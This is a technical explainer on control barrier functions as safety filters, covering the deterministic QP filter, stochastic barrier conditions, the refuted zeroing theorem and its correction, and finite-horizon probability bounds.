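# Control barrier functions under random dynamics as safety filters for neural networks

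## Safe sets, barrier functions and random motion

In control theory, a control barrier function (CBF) scores how far a system is from an unsafe region. Engineers use CBFs to build safety filters, which sit between a controller and the machine it drives. A safety filter lets harmless commands through and changes the others as little as it can. The method was developed mainly for cars, quadrotors and walking robots, but it requires only a state, an input and a rule for how the input changes the state. Researchers have therefore begun to apply it to neural networks that produce images, text or robot plans. Many of these systems involve randomness, which makes the theory harder. This section starts with the predictable case because the theory for random systems modifies it.

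### States, inputs and safe sets

The state x is a list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. The input u is whatever the controller can set. Take adaptive cruise control, one of two car problems in the paper by Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. The state there has to include the car's speed and its gap to the car ahead, and the input is the force that drives or brakes the car. The dynamics, meaning the rule for how the state changes, have the form

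ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The dot stands for the rate of change over time. The term f(x) describes how the system moves when the input is zero, as when a car coasts and slowly loses speed. The matrix g(x) converts the input into motion. Both may depend on x in complicated ways, but u enters only linearly, so the filter described later takes little computation.

The designer then picks a function h. The safe set is the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. For the car, h could be the gap minus the shortest acceptable following distance. The goal is forward invariance, meaning that a trajectory that starts in the safe set never leaves it. This literature uses "safe" only in this sense, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that h leaves out, such as a cyclist in the next lane.

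*Control Barrier Functions*, a survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), traces the basic test for invariance to Mitio Nagumo in the 1940s. A system without inputs stays in the safe set if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary. Only the boundary matters because a continuous path has to cross it to leave the set.

The test has two side conditions, and Prajna's *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005) gives a small example of what goes wrong without each. In the notation used here, the first example has ẋ = 1 and h = −x³, so the safe set is x ≤ 0. At the boundary ḣ = −3x² = 0, which passes the test, but the state crosses the boundary at constant speed. This happens because h is flat there, so its rate of change is zero whichever way the state moves. The theory therefore requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary. The second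 example has ẋ = x^(1/3) and h = −x. Starting from x = 0, one solution stays at zero forever and another leaves the safe set along x(t) = (2t/3)^(3/2), so the equation does not determine which path the state takes. To rule this out, the theory assumes that f and g are locally Lipschitz, which means that within any small region their values change by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

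### From certificates to control

*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced barrier functions to safety verification. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with discrete switches, as when software turns a controller on and off. The usual way to prove such a system safe was to compute every state it could reach, which is very hard when the dynamics are nonlinear. Prajna and Jadbabaie instead looked for a function B, called a barrier certificate. For the continuous part of the motion, B must be positive on the unsafe region, zero or negative on all starting states, and not increasing along the motion wherever B = 0. B then starts at or below zero and cannot rise above it, so the system never reaches the unsafe region.

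With B = −h, this is again close to Nagumo's test. The advance was mostly computational. When polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial B by requiring certain expressions to be sums of squares, which guarantees that they are non-negative. The search is a convex optimisation problem if B is required not to increase anywhere, which is stricter than the proof needs. A companion paper, *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), treated random systems and computed an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe region. Prajna and co-authors combined the worst-case and random versions in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007).

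A certificate passes judgement on a system whose controller already exists. Choosing the input is a different problem, and early control versions of the idea asked for an input that keeps ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. This is safe but needlessly strict. Under it a car that is a kilometre behind the next one could never close the gap to 900 metres. In their 2016 paper, whose journal version followed in 2017, Ames and colleagues replaced the zero on the right-hand side with something looser:

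L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

L_f h, the gradient of h multiplied by f, is the rate at which h changes through the system's own motion. L_g h, the gradient multiplied by g, is a row of numbers that give the effect of one unit of each input component on the rate of change of h. The left side is therefore ḣ. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region of interest, at least one available input satisfies the inequality.

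The right side limits how fast h may fall. Far inside the safe set, h is large, so α(h) is large and the system may approach the boundary quickly. The limit tightens as h shrinks and reaches zero on the boundary, where the condition becomes Nagumo's. With α(h) = γh, h(t) never falls below h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero without reaching it. A large γ allows a fast approach and late braking, while a small γ makes the filter intervene early.

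The condition is also useful outside the safe set. There h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise. Ames and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that this matters in practice, because modelling errors and disturbances push real machines out of the safe set, and a controller that obeys the condition drives them back.

The looser condition loses little generality. Suppose the safe set is compact (closed and of finite extent) and the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary. Then if any control law keeps the system in the set, h satisfies the CBF condition there for some α. This can fail when the set is unbounded. Ames and colleagues give a two-dimensional example where ḣ = x₁h + 1. On the boundary ḣ = 1, so the system never leaves the set. But at any fixed positive h, ḣ decreases without bound as x₁ goes to minus infinity, so no single α satisfies the condition throughout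 the set.

The same paper covers a second family, reciprocal barriers, such as B = 1/h, which grow without limit at the boundary. The condition Ḃ ≤ α(1/B) caps their growth rate. The version above is called a zeroing barrier because h goes to zero at the boundary. Engineers often prefer zeroing barriers because very large numbers are awkward on an embedded computer and because 1/h stops working as a barrier once the system has left the safe set. The choice is largely one of convenience for predictable systems, but it matters more when there is noise.

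### The filter

Usually somebody already has a controller that does the job well and has no safety guarantee. Its output is the nominal input, u_nom. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program (QP), since the cost is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. With a single constraint and no limits on the input, it has a solution that fits on one line. First measure how much room the nominal input leaves:

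s = L_f h + L_g h·u_nom + α(h).

If s ≥ 0, the nominal input already satisfies the condition and the filter returns it unchanged. If s < 0, the best u lies exactly on the edge of the permitted region. To find it, attach a multiplier μ to the constraint and set the derivative of

½‖u − u_nom‖² − μ(L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h))

with respect to u to zero. This gives u = u_nom + μ(L_g h)ᵀ. Putting that back into the constraint, now as an equality, gives s + μ‖L_g h‖² = 0, so μ = −s/‖L_g h‖². Both cases together read

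u = u_nom + (max(0, −s) / ‖L_g h‖²)·(L_g h)ᵀ.

Matias and Silvestre (2026), in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, write the solution in the same multiplier form for barriers that can also change with time. The permitted inputs fill one side of a flat surface, and the filter moves u_nom to the nearest point on that surface. This changes the command only along the direction that raises h fastest.

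As a one-dimensional example, suppose a point moves along a line with ẋ = u and must stay at or below x = 1, so h = 1 − x. Take α(h) = 2h. The point is at x = 0.9, and the nominal controller outputs u = 1, which moves it towards the limit. Here h = 0.1, L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1, so the condition is −u ≥ −0.2, or u ≤ 0.2. In the formula, s = −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so the correction is 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 and the filter returns u = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

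If the nominal controller keeps outputting u = 1, the filter does nothing until x = 0.5, where the limit 2h is exactly 1. The point then slows down as it approaches x = 1. One second after passing 0.9 it is at about 0.986, and it never reaches 1. If a disturbance pushed it to x = 1.1, the condition would become u ≤ −0.2 and the filter would move it back toward 1. With α(h) = 10h, the filter would still allow the full command at x = 0.9.

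The formula divides by ‖L_g h‖², so it is undefined wherever L_g h = 0. There the input has no immediate effect on h, so either every input satisfies the condition or none does. The definition of a CBF excludes the second case. The problem is common in mechanics. If h depends only on position and the input is a force, the force changes the velocity first and h only afterwards, so L_g h is zero everywhere. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the input appears, which is two here. Ames and colleagues handle this by building a new barrier from h and its derivatives, but their construction assumes that the input has no limits, and they left the case of limited inputs as an open question.

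Real inputs have limits, such as the maximum force of a car's brakes. These limits add linear constraints, so the filter needs a numerical solver instead of the formula. The extra computation is manageable for machines with a few motors. Related quadratic programs for stabilising motion had already run on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars, at 200 to 1,000 solutions per second. The 2016 paper combines safety and performance in one such program. In cruise control, holding the desired speed is a soft goal that can be relaxed, while keeping the gap to the car ahead is a hard constraint.

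### Adding noise

The standard model of continuous random jitter is Brownian motion, W. It starts at zero. Over a stretch of time of length t it changes by a Gaussian random amount with mean zero and variance t, and its changes over separate stretches are independent. The typical size of a change is therefore √t. Over a hundredth of a second that is 0.1, ten times the length of the interval, and the ratio gets worse as the interval shrinks. A Brownian path is continuous but has no velocity at any point, so an equation for ẋ no longer makes sense. Mathematicians write small increments instead, which gives a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

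dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW.

The first term is the drift, the predictable part of the motion. The second is the diffusion, in which the matrix σ(x) sets how strongly and in which directions the noise moves the state.

The meaning of the state, input and noise depends on the system. In a robot, the state is typically the positions and velocities of the joints, the input is the motor torques, and the noise represents bumps, slipping and other disturbances that the model leaves out. A diffusion model turns random numbers into an image or a plan through many small denoising steps. Its state is the partly denoised sample, its input is a correction to the next step, and its noise is the fresh randomness that many samplers add at each step. In a language model, the state can be the text so far or a hidden state (the activation vector at one layer for one token position), the input is a change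 to the next-token probabilities or to that vector, and the noise is the random draw of each token. These draws are discrete jumps, so the Brownian model fits them only loosely.

Noise changes how h moves, and in a way that ordinary calculus misses. Expand h to second order over a small step:

dh ≈ ∇hᵀdx + ½ dxᵀ∇²h dx.

Here ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how h curves. For smooth motion the second term is of order dt², so we can drop it. With noise, substituting the SDE for dx in that term gives products of order dt², dW dt and dW². If dt = 0.0001, a typical dW is about 0.01, so dW dt is about 0.000001 and dt² is smaller still. Both disappear in the limit, but dW² is about 0.0001, the same size as dt, so it stays.

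Pollock, in *Ito's Lemma*, states the resulting rules: dW² = dt, dW·dt = 0 and dt² = 0. The first looks odd because a random quantity sits on the left and a fixed one on the right. It works because dW² has mean dt and its fluctuations average out over many small steps. With several independent sources of noise, the cross products between different sources average to zero as well. What remains of the second-order term is half the trace of σᵀ∇²hσ, multiplied by dt, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Altogether

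dh = [L_f h + L_g h·u + ½ tr(σᵀ∇²hσ)] dt + ∇hᵀσ dW.

The trace term is the Itô correction. The whole bracket is the average rate of change of h. Prajna describes the operator that produces it as the "stochastic analog of the Lie derivative", which for h is L_f h in the deterministic case. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) applies the same expansion to a barrier on a system with a control input.

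The sign of the correction depends on which way h curves. Let x be a single number with no drift and σ = 0.5, and let the safe set be the interval from −1 to 1, with h = 1 − x². The second derivative is −2, so the correction is ½ × 0.25 × (−2) = −0.25, and h falls on average by 0.25 per unit of time even without drift. The average of x², calculated directly, grows at the same rate because the noise spreads the state out. If the safe set were everything outside the interval, with h = x² − 1, the correction would be +0.25 and noise would raise h on average.

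The correction also depends on which function describes the set. For the point that has to stay below 1, h = 1 − x is linear, so its correction is zero. The reciprocal barrier B = 1/h describes the interior of the same set, but its correction is σ²/h³, which grows without bound near the boundary. With σ = 0.1, the correction is 10 when h = 0.1 and 10,000 when h = 0.01.

A zero correction does not make the point safe, however. With noise of strength σ = 0.1, the earlier filter permits a velocity of 0.2 at x = 0.9. Over a hundredth of a second, that velocity moves the point by 0.002, while the noise typically moves it by 0.01. At x = 0.999, the permitted drift over the same interval is only 0.00002 but the noise is as strong as before, so the point has about a 46 per cent chance of ending the interval beyond the limit. The filter keeps the drift of h within its bound throughout, but that bound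 does not restrict the dW term, so a condition for noisy systems has to handle that term in some other way.

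## Conditions that promise safety with probability one

When the model contains noise, a designer has to decide what safety guarantee the filter should provide. The strict option requires forward invariance almost surely, meaning that the probability of ever leaving the safe set is zero. The looser option allows a small exit probability within a stated horizon. Under the corrected version of a published theorem, the strict guarantee generally requires inputs that grow without limit near the boundary of the safe set. The original version, which stood for a few years, wrongly implied that this guarantee required hardly more than the ordinary filter.

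### Clark's two conditions

We write m_h for the drift of h (the whole bracket in the Itô formula) and σ_h = ∇hᵀσ for its diffusion, so that dh = m_h dt + σ_h dW. With several sources of noise, σ_h² is the sum of the squared entries of σ_h.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Andrew Clark gives one condition for each family of barriers. The zeroing condition is the deterministic one with the Itô drift in place of ḣ and with α(h) = h:

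m_h ≥ −h wherever h > 0.

The reciprocal condition applies to a function B that goes to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. B must lie between 1/α₁(h) and 1/α₂(h), and its drift, including the Itô correction, must be at most α₃(h). Each α is strictly increasing and zero at zero. Clark's theorems state that a system that starts in the safe set and satisfies either condition at every moment stays there forever with probability one.

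The reciprocal condition came from an earlier conference paper. The zeroing condition was new and looked more useful. At the boundary it requires only m_h ≥ 0, which a modest input can often satisfy, and h is still defined if the state leaves the safe set. Clark based three more theorems on it, covering constraints of high relative degree, linear systems whose safe set is a half-space, and systems that the controller observes only through noisy sensors.

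### The counterexample

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the zeroing theorem with a simple counterexample. (The original theorem was also Clark's.) The system is Brownian motion with no drift and no input, so x = W, and h(x) = x makes the safe set x ≥ 0. Since m_h = 0, the zeroing condition is 0 ≥ −x, which is true for every positive x. But W has a normal distribution with mean zero, so at any later time x is negative with probability one half.

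Starting further inside the safe set only delays the exit. From x = 1, the path has about a 32 per cent chance of touching zero by time 1 and a 92 per cent chance by time 100, and the chance approaches 100 per cent as time goes on.

A controller that actively filters its input also fails, as the example of the point that had to stay below 1 showed. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) had already noticed in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* that Clark's theorem contradicted another published result. They found the same failure for a point on a line whose nominal input pushes it towards the boundary.

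### The gap in the proof

Clark's proof fixes a small level θ, no higher than the starting value of h, and divides time into stretches where h is above θ and stretches where it is below. The proof compares h with an artificial process U that starts at θ. U stays constant while h is above θ, and has the same noise as h and a drift of −θ while h is below. If h ≥ U at the start of a stretch, then h ≥ U at its end, so the inequality holds for every stretch by induction. Doob's martingale inequality, a standard bound on large excursions, then shows that the probability of U falling noticeably below zero can be made arbitrarily small. Since h ≥ U, the same is true of h.

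The induction is valid for every stretch on the list, but the list may not cover all of time. A Brownian path that touches θ crosses it infinitely often in any interval that follows, however short, whereas a smooth path would take some time between crossings. For their example, So and colleagues prove that, with probability one, all the crossing times after the start coincide. The induction then goes through infinitely many steps without advancing in time, so it establishes nothing about what happens afterwards.

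Clark had used the same argument for the reciprocal condition. So and colleagues found no counterexample to that result and gave a different proof, using Tanaka's formula. The formula contains a term called local time, which measures how much a path stays near a given level. They start the comparison process for B at a value high enough to offset the local time with high probability, then show that B is unlikely to exceed a sufficiently large number K. Hence B stays finite and h stays positive. This approach does not repair the zeroing theorem, because local time can reduce h by a finite amount, and h can fall by only θ before it reaches zero. A finite increase in B is harmless because safety fails only if B becomes infinite.

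When h has a maximum H, a shorter argument shows why the reciprocal condition works. The drift of B is then at most c = α₃(H). If we stop the process when B first reaches K, the expected value of B at time t is at most B(0) + ct. Since B is never negative, the probability that it has reached K by time t is at most (B(0) + ct)/K, which goes to zero as K grows.

### The corrected condition

Since the reciprocal theorem survives, one can translate it back into a condition on h. Take B = 1/h. Its first derivative with respect to h is −1/h² and its second is 2/h³, so by Itô's formula the drift of B is

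−m_h/h² + σ_h²/h³.

Requiring this to be at most α₃(h) and multiplying by −h², which reverses the inequality, gives

m_h − σ_h²/h ≥ −h²α₃(h).

Compared with the zeroing condition, this one has an extra term, σ_h²/h, on the left. The term goes to infinity at the boundary unless the noise in h vanishes there, and m_h has to grow with it. For the point that must stay below 1, with σ = 0.1 and α₃(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ h³ − 0.01/h. At x = 0.9, the filter has to move the point back at a speed of about 0.1, whereas the deterministic filter let it advance at 0.2. The required speed rises to about 1 at x = 0.99 and about 10 at x = 0.999.

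Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, give a similar example, ẋ = x + u with the same limit at 1. Without noise the reciprocal condition is u ≤ h³ − x, which tends to a harmless −1 at the boundary. With noise it is u ≤ h³ − x − σ²/h, which tends to minus infinity. (The paper prints 2σ²/h, having lost the factor of one half in the Itô correction.)

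Nishimura and Hoshino had reached a slightly more permissive condition a year before the refutation. They let B grow in proportion to itself, and in the notation used here their condition reduces to

m_h − σ_h²/h ≥ −ch

for some positive constant c. Near the boundary ch is much larger than h²α₃(h), and the difference can matter. Suppose dx = σx dW and h = x. This process never reaches zero, because its noise fades as it gets close. Here m_h = 0 and σ_h²/h = σ²h, so the Nishimura–Hoshino condition holds with c = σ². The condition of So and colleagues fails for small h, although the system is perfectly safe.

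So and colleagues list five later works that had used the false guarantee: a 2021 paper by Marcus Pereira and co-authors on optimal control with deep networks, a 2022 paper by Lin Song and co-authors on networked agents, and three 2023 papers, two by Matti Vahs and Jana Tumova and one by Clinton Enwerem and John Baras on collective control. At least one of these lines of work has since adopted the corrected condition. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) applies it to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows or avoids a moving object. The inequality subtracts one term of the form σ_h²/h for the vehicle's noise and another for the object's, so the vehicle's input must also compensate for randomness in the object's motion. The probability-one guarantee covers a cautious estimate of risk, which the filter computes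 from samples of where the object might be, and does not guarantee that collisions have probability zero.

### How fast the push has to grow

One might conclude that unlimited inputs are what makes the reciprocal condition safe. So and colleagues show that they are not enough, and that the rate of growth near the boundary decides the matter. The relevant quantity is the ratio m_h/σ_h². Running a process at double speed doubles both the drift and the squared diffusion, which changes when the path arrives somewhere but not where it goes. Suppose that

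m_h/σ_h² = γh^(−p)

for a positive constant γ (unrelated to the γ of the deterministic filter). If p is below 1 and σ_h does not fade away, the process reaches zero with positive probability. With σ_h = 1 and m_h = 1/√h, for instance, the push becomes infinite at the boundary and the state can still get there. If p = 1, the process never reaches zero when γ ≥ 1/2, and it can when γ is smaller. If p is above 1, it never does.

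The calculation behind this looks for a function S(h) that has no drift. By Itô's formula this means S′m_h + ½S″σ_h² = 0, so S′ is the exponential of −2 times the integral of the ratio. A process without drift is a fair game, and in a fair game the chance of getting from h₀ down to a before rising to b is

(S(b) − S(h₀)) / (S(b) − S(a)).

As a shrinks to zero, the chance goes to zero if S(a) goes to minus infinity, and stays positive if S(a) has a finite limit. For p = 1, S′ = h^(−2γ), so S is a negative multiple of h^(1−2γ) when γ > 1/2 and is ln h when γ = 1/2. Both go to minus infinity as h goes to zero. For γ < 1/2, S stays finite at zero. For p below 1, the integral of the ratio is finite near zero, so S is finite there too.

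The Bessel process gives the case p = 1 a geometric meaning. It is the distance from the origin of a Brownian motion in n dimensions, and as Wang and colleagues note, it satisfies

dh = (n − 1)/(2h) dt + dW.

The drift arises because most directions lead away from a nearby point, and the proportion grows with the dimension. In n dimensions, γ = (n − 1)/2. In one dimension, γ = 0 and the particle keeps returning to the origin. In two dimensions γ is exactly 1/2, and in three it is 1.

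The two-dimensional case is borderline. With probability one, a Brownian particle in a plane never returns to its exact starting point but eventually comes back within any positive distance of it. Starting from h = 1, the chance that h falls to one millionth before it rises to one million is one half, since S = ln h and the two targets are equally far away on a logarithmic scale. In three dimensions the same chance is about one in a million. In their main text, So and colleagues state that h stays above some positive level in all the safe cases. Their appendix correctly contradicts this for γ = 1/2 and for p above 1, where h comes arbitrarily close to zero. In all the safe cases, h still never reaches the boundary. But coming arbitrarily close to it is awkward for an engineer because the drift becomes very large. In the two-dimensional case with σ_h = 1, the drift is 500,000 when h is one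 millionth.

Near the boundary, the corrected condition requires a ratio of about 1/h, so γ = 1, which is twice the threshold. The factor of two comes from choosing B = 1/h. With B = h^(−k), the same derivation gives a ratio of (k + 1)/(2h), which approaches the threshold as k approaches zero. A designer can therefore choose a smaller k, which allows smaller inputs but leaves less margin.

The same growth rate appears in optimal control. Nikitin (2026), in *Boundary gradient asymptotics for superquadratic viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equations via optimal control*, considers a particle with noise √2 dW that must never leave a bounded region with a smooth boundary. The controller incurs a penalty at a rate proportional to ‖u‖^q, where u is the input and q is between 1 and 2, plus a bounded penalty that depends on position. Nikitin proves that, near the boundary, the optimal input pushes inwards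 with strength close to q/h, where h is the distance to the boundary. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions had proved this only under additional assumptions about the shape of the region, and had conjectured that it holds without them.

 

The squared diffusion in Nikitin's problem is 2, so the ratio is q/(2h), with γ between 1/2 and 1. Even when all control input is penalized, γ has to stay above the threshold, and it decreases towards the threshold as q approaches 1.

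Another way to build such a controller is to condition the unfiltered process on never leaving the safe set. In *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion*, Wang, Teter and colleagues (2025) compute the extra drift that this conditioning adds, then look for an input that produces it. For driftless noise of strength σ on the interval from −1 to 1, the extra drift is −(πσ²/2)·tan(πx/2), a formula Nishimura and Hoshino had already obtained from a sine-shaped barrier. Near either end its strength is about σ²/h, so γ = 1 again. A push twice as hard also keeps the state inside, contrary to their claim that the method finds every controller that does so. An input that cannot reproduce the extra drift exactly may still push inward hard enough, so their claim that no such controller exists when their test fails is also too strong.

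### What bounded inputs cannot do

All of these controllers need unbounded inputs where noise acts across the boundary. Wang, Teter and colleagues recall an older theorem that explains why. Under smoothness assumptions, a set is invariant with probability one exactly when it is invariant for a related noise-free system under disturbances of any size in the directions the noise can act. If σ_h is not zero at the boundary, such a disturbance can push the state out, and no bounded input can stop it. Lise and Touzi (2026), in *Singular Backward SDEs for Optimal Control with State Constraints*, likewise note that bounded feedback cannot in general enforce such constraints when noise acts in every direction.

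If the safe set and the inputs are bounded and noise acts in every direction, the state eventually leaves the set with probability one. From any state in the set, the chance of leaving during the next unit of time is at least some fixed ε > 0, so the chance of staying inside for n units is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

Nishimura and Hoshino consider a point with noise of strength 0.1 and a total input of at most 1. They put the probability that it stays safe forever at no less than 0.862 if it starts more than about 0.01 inside the boundary. But their derivation covers only a single visit to the strip next to the boundary. In their simulated example, the nominal input keeps pushing the point back towards that strip, and the risk accumulates with each visit. By the standard formula for hitting times, the point eventually leaves the safe set with probability one, after roughly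 40 units of time on average.

Digital controllers have a related problem even if their inputs are unlimited, because they hold each input fixed until the next update. If the point is again at x = 0.999, with σ = 0.1 and an update every hundredth of a second, the corrected filter commands a velocity of −10 and holds it. The point then has about a 14 per cent chance of crossing the limit before the next update, compared with 92 per cent under the deterministic filter. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that when a system moves in discrete steps and the disturbance has no upper bound, as with Gaussian noise, the state eventually leaves the safe set with probability one, so the paper uses a finite horizon.

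Lise and Touzi mention keeping generative diffusion models within a prescribed region as a possible application of their constrained processes. The control input in these models is computed in software, so no physical actuator limits its size. But samplers also advance in finite steps, and any step that ends by adding Gaussian noise can put the sample outside the region.

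## Bounding the chance of failure over a finite horizon

A designer can choose a horizon, such as 500 controller steps, and set the maximum acceptable probability that the state leaves the safe set at any point before the horizon ends. This guarantee holds in discrete time, where digital controllers and samplers run, and unlike a guarantee of permanent safety, it does not require inputs to grow without limit near the boundary. The filter can enforce it by limiting either how far h falls on average or the risk of each step.

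### Limiting the average fall of h

Let x_k be the state after k steps. Suppose that at every state in the safe set the filter chooses an input for which

E[h(x_{k+1}) | x_k] ≥ a·h(x_k),

where E is the expected value and a is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose also that h never exceeds M. Then

P(safe for K steps) ≥ a^K·h(x₀)/M.

The condition is the discrete-time, averaged version of ḣ ≥ −γh. It limits the average decrease in h at each step to a fixed proportion of h, so a single unlucky step can still take the state outside the safe set.

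To prove the bound, fix the horizon K and follow the quantity

S_k = a^(K−k)·h(x_k)

until the state leaves the safe set or the horizon ends, whichever comes first. While the state is safe, the expected value of S_{k+1} is a^(K−k−1) times the expected next h, which is at least a^(K−k)·h(x_k), or S_k. Probabilists call such a process a submartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never below its current one. Its expected value when we stop is therefore at least its starting value, a^K·h(x₀). On the paths that left the safe set, h is negative at the moment of exit, and so is S. On the paths that survived, S equals h(x_K), which is at most M. The expected value at the stop is thus at most M times the probability of surviving, so

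a^K·h(x₀) ≤ M·P(safe for K steps).

Dividing by M gives the result. Papers often derive it from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative process with no upward drift ever climbs above a given level. Applying the inequality to M − S gives the same bound.

With a = 0.99, h(x₀) = 0.9 and M = 1, the system stays safe with probability at least 81 per cent for 10 steps, 33 per cent for 100 and 0.6 per cent for 500. At 100 updates a second, 500 steps last five seconds. Guaranteeing 80 per cent over that time would require an a of about 0.9998, which means that the filter could allow almost no decrease in h on average. The bound also can't exceed h(x₀)/M, so it gives only 90 per cent here even for a horizon of zero steps, when a system that starts safe is certain to be safe.

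In continuous time the condition is m_h ≥ −kh for a rate k > 0, where m_h is again the drift of h. The product e^(−k(T−t))·h then has no downward drift, and the same argument gives

P(safe until time T) ≥ e^(−kT)·h(x₀)/M.

Wang and colleagues print the maximum of h in the exponent, but their inequality leads to k. Clark's zeroing condition is the case k = 1. It gives this decaying bound when h is bounded, but it doesn't give safety with probability one.

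### How loose the bound is

For Brownian motion one can work out the exact answer and compare. Let a point with noise of strength σ and no drift start at distance d from a single boundary. Once a path has touched the boundary, it is equally likely to finish on either side, because any continuation and its mirror image have the same probability. So half of the paths that touch the boundary before time T are beyond it at time T. This is the reflection principle, and it gives

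P(exit by T) = 2·P(σW_T > d),

which one can read off a table of the normal distribution.

Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, test their methods on a random walk that suits the comparison. Each step is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, the walk starts within 0.1 of the centre, and the horizon is 20 steps. Take h = 1 − x². Since x² grows by 0.01 per step on average, h falls by 0.01. A fall of fixed size does not fit the proportional condition, which allows no average fall at the boundary, but the same proof works if h loses at most β per step on average:

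P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x₀) − Kβ)/M.

From x = 0.1, this bound is 1 − (0.99 − 0.2) = 0.21. Chen and colleagues used a computer to search polynomials of degree four for a better function than x², and the best bound they found was 0.19. By the reflection principle, Brownian motion with the same variance reaches the nearer end of the interval with probability 0.044 and the farther end with probability 0.014, about 0.06 in all. The walk can leave the interval only at its steps, so its true probability of leaving is lower, about 0.04, and both bounds overstate it more than fourfold.

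Much of the bound's slack comes from the last step of the proof, which treats every surviving path as if it ended at the safest possible state. How much this loosens the bound depends on h. For Brownian motion on the same interval with σ = 0.1, one alternative is h = cos(πx/2), which Nishimura and Hoshino used for confinement. Its Itô correction is exactly proportional to h, at about −0.0123·h, so k = 0.0123 without any input. Starting from the centre, the cosine gives a survival probability of at least 29 per cent over 100 units of time, and the true value is 37 per cent. The bound from 1 − x² has reached zero by then. At long horizons the cosine bound stays at about 79 per cent of the true survival probability, so it decays at the right rate and is too low only by a constant factor.

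Chen and colleagues use dynamic programming to explain why barrier function bounds are loose. Dynamic programming computes the exact probability of leaving the safe set by the horizon, working backwards from the final step. At that step, the probability is 1 outside the safe set and 0 inside. One step earlier, the probability for a safe state is the average of those values over the possible next states, and the same calculation is repeated back to the start. The table of values becomes enormous when the state has many dimensions. A barrier function replaces the table with a formula that lies above the exact exit probability at every step.

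Earlier conditions restricted their constants to keep the formula's value above 1 outside the safe set throughout the horizon. Chen and colleagues noticed that, at each unsafe state, the formula either only rises or only falls as the steps go back, so checking the first and last steps is enough. This improves the best bound only slightly. In their other example, each step multiplies the state by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5, and the exact exit probability over 50 steps is 0.2321. The best bound from the new condition is 0.5891, against 0.5903 from the old one. But the new condition is much less sensitive to a constant that the user must choose in advance. At one setting, the old condition gives 0.7428 and the new one 0.5915. On the Gaussian walk, the new method only matches the better of the two older methods at every setting.

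A designer who sees only a bound of 0.59 can't tell whether the system is dangerous or the barrier function is poor. An upper bound on the probability of staying safe helps distinguish the two. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) obtains one by reversing the inequalities of Chen and colleagues. Unlike an earlier condition of this kind, it does not require the barrier function to be bounded. That matters for computer searches, which mostly use polynomials, because a nonconstant polynomial is unbounded on an unbounded region.

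The first example is a random walk that starts at −0.9, takes steps uniform between −1 and 1, and must stay at or below zero for 10 steps. A polynomial of degree 14 gives an upper bound of 0.5141 on the probability of staying there, and simulation gives 0.4794. In a two-species population model, where the older condition also applies, the upper bound drops from 0.9445 with the older condition to 0.8202 with the new one, and simulation gives 0.8141. An upper bound does not guarantee safety by itself, but together with a lower bound it shows how much a better h could still tighten the bounds.

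### Limiting the risk of each step

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* replaces the condition on the average with one on a probability. At every state in the safe set, the filter must choose an input for which

P(h(x_{k+1}) ≥ a·h(x_k)) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the present state is safe, a·h(x_k) is at least zero, so the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying these conditional probabilities over K steps gives

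P(safe for K steps) ≥ (1 − δ)^K.

The bound does not depend on M or the starting value of h, so it is the same whether the state starts in the middle of the safe set or at its edge. It also does not depend on the constant a, which may be zero. A larger a only makes the state approach the boundary more gradually.

A failure probability of δ = 0.001 per step guarantees only a 61 per cent chance of staying safe over 500 steps. To guarantee 99 per cent, δ has to be about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 steps. How hard this is depends on what the designer knows about the noise. If the next value of h is Gaussian, the filter must keep its mean 3.1 standard deviations above the required level for δ = 0.001 and 4.1 for δ = 0.00002, an increase of only one standard deviation.

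A designer who knows only the mean and the variance can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution. The clearance is then s·√((1 − δ)/δ), which is 32 s for δ = 0.001 and 224 s for δ = 0.00002. Few safe sets are wide enough for that. A third version needs only the mean and an upper limit b on h(x_{k+1}) − a·h(x_k). By Markov's inequality, the mean of that difference must be at least (1 − δ)b, so for δ = 0.00002 the filter would have to keep the mean within 0.002 per cent of b.

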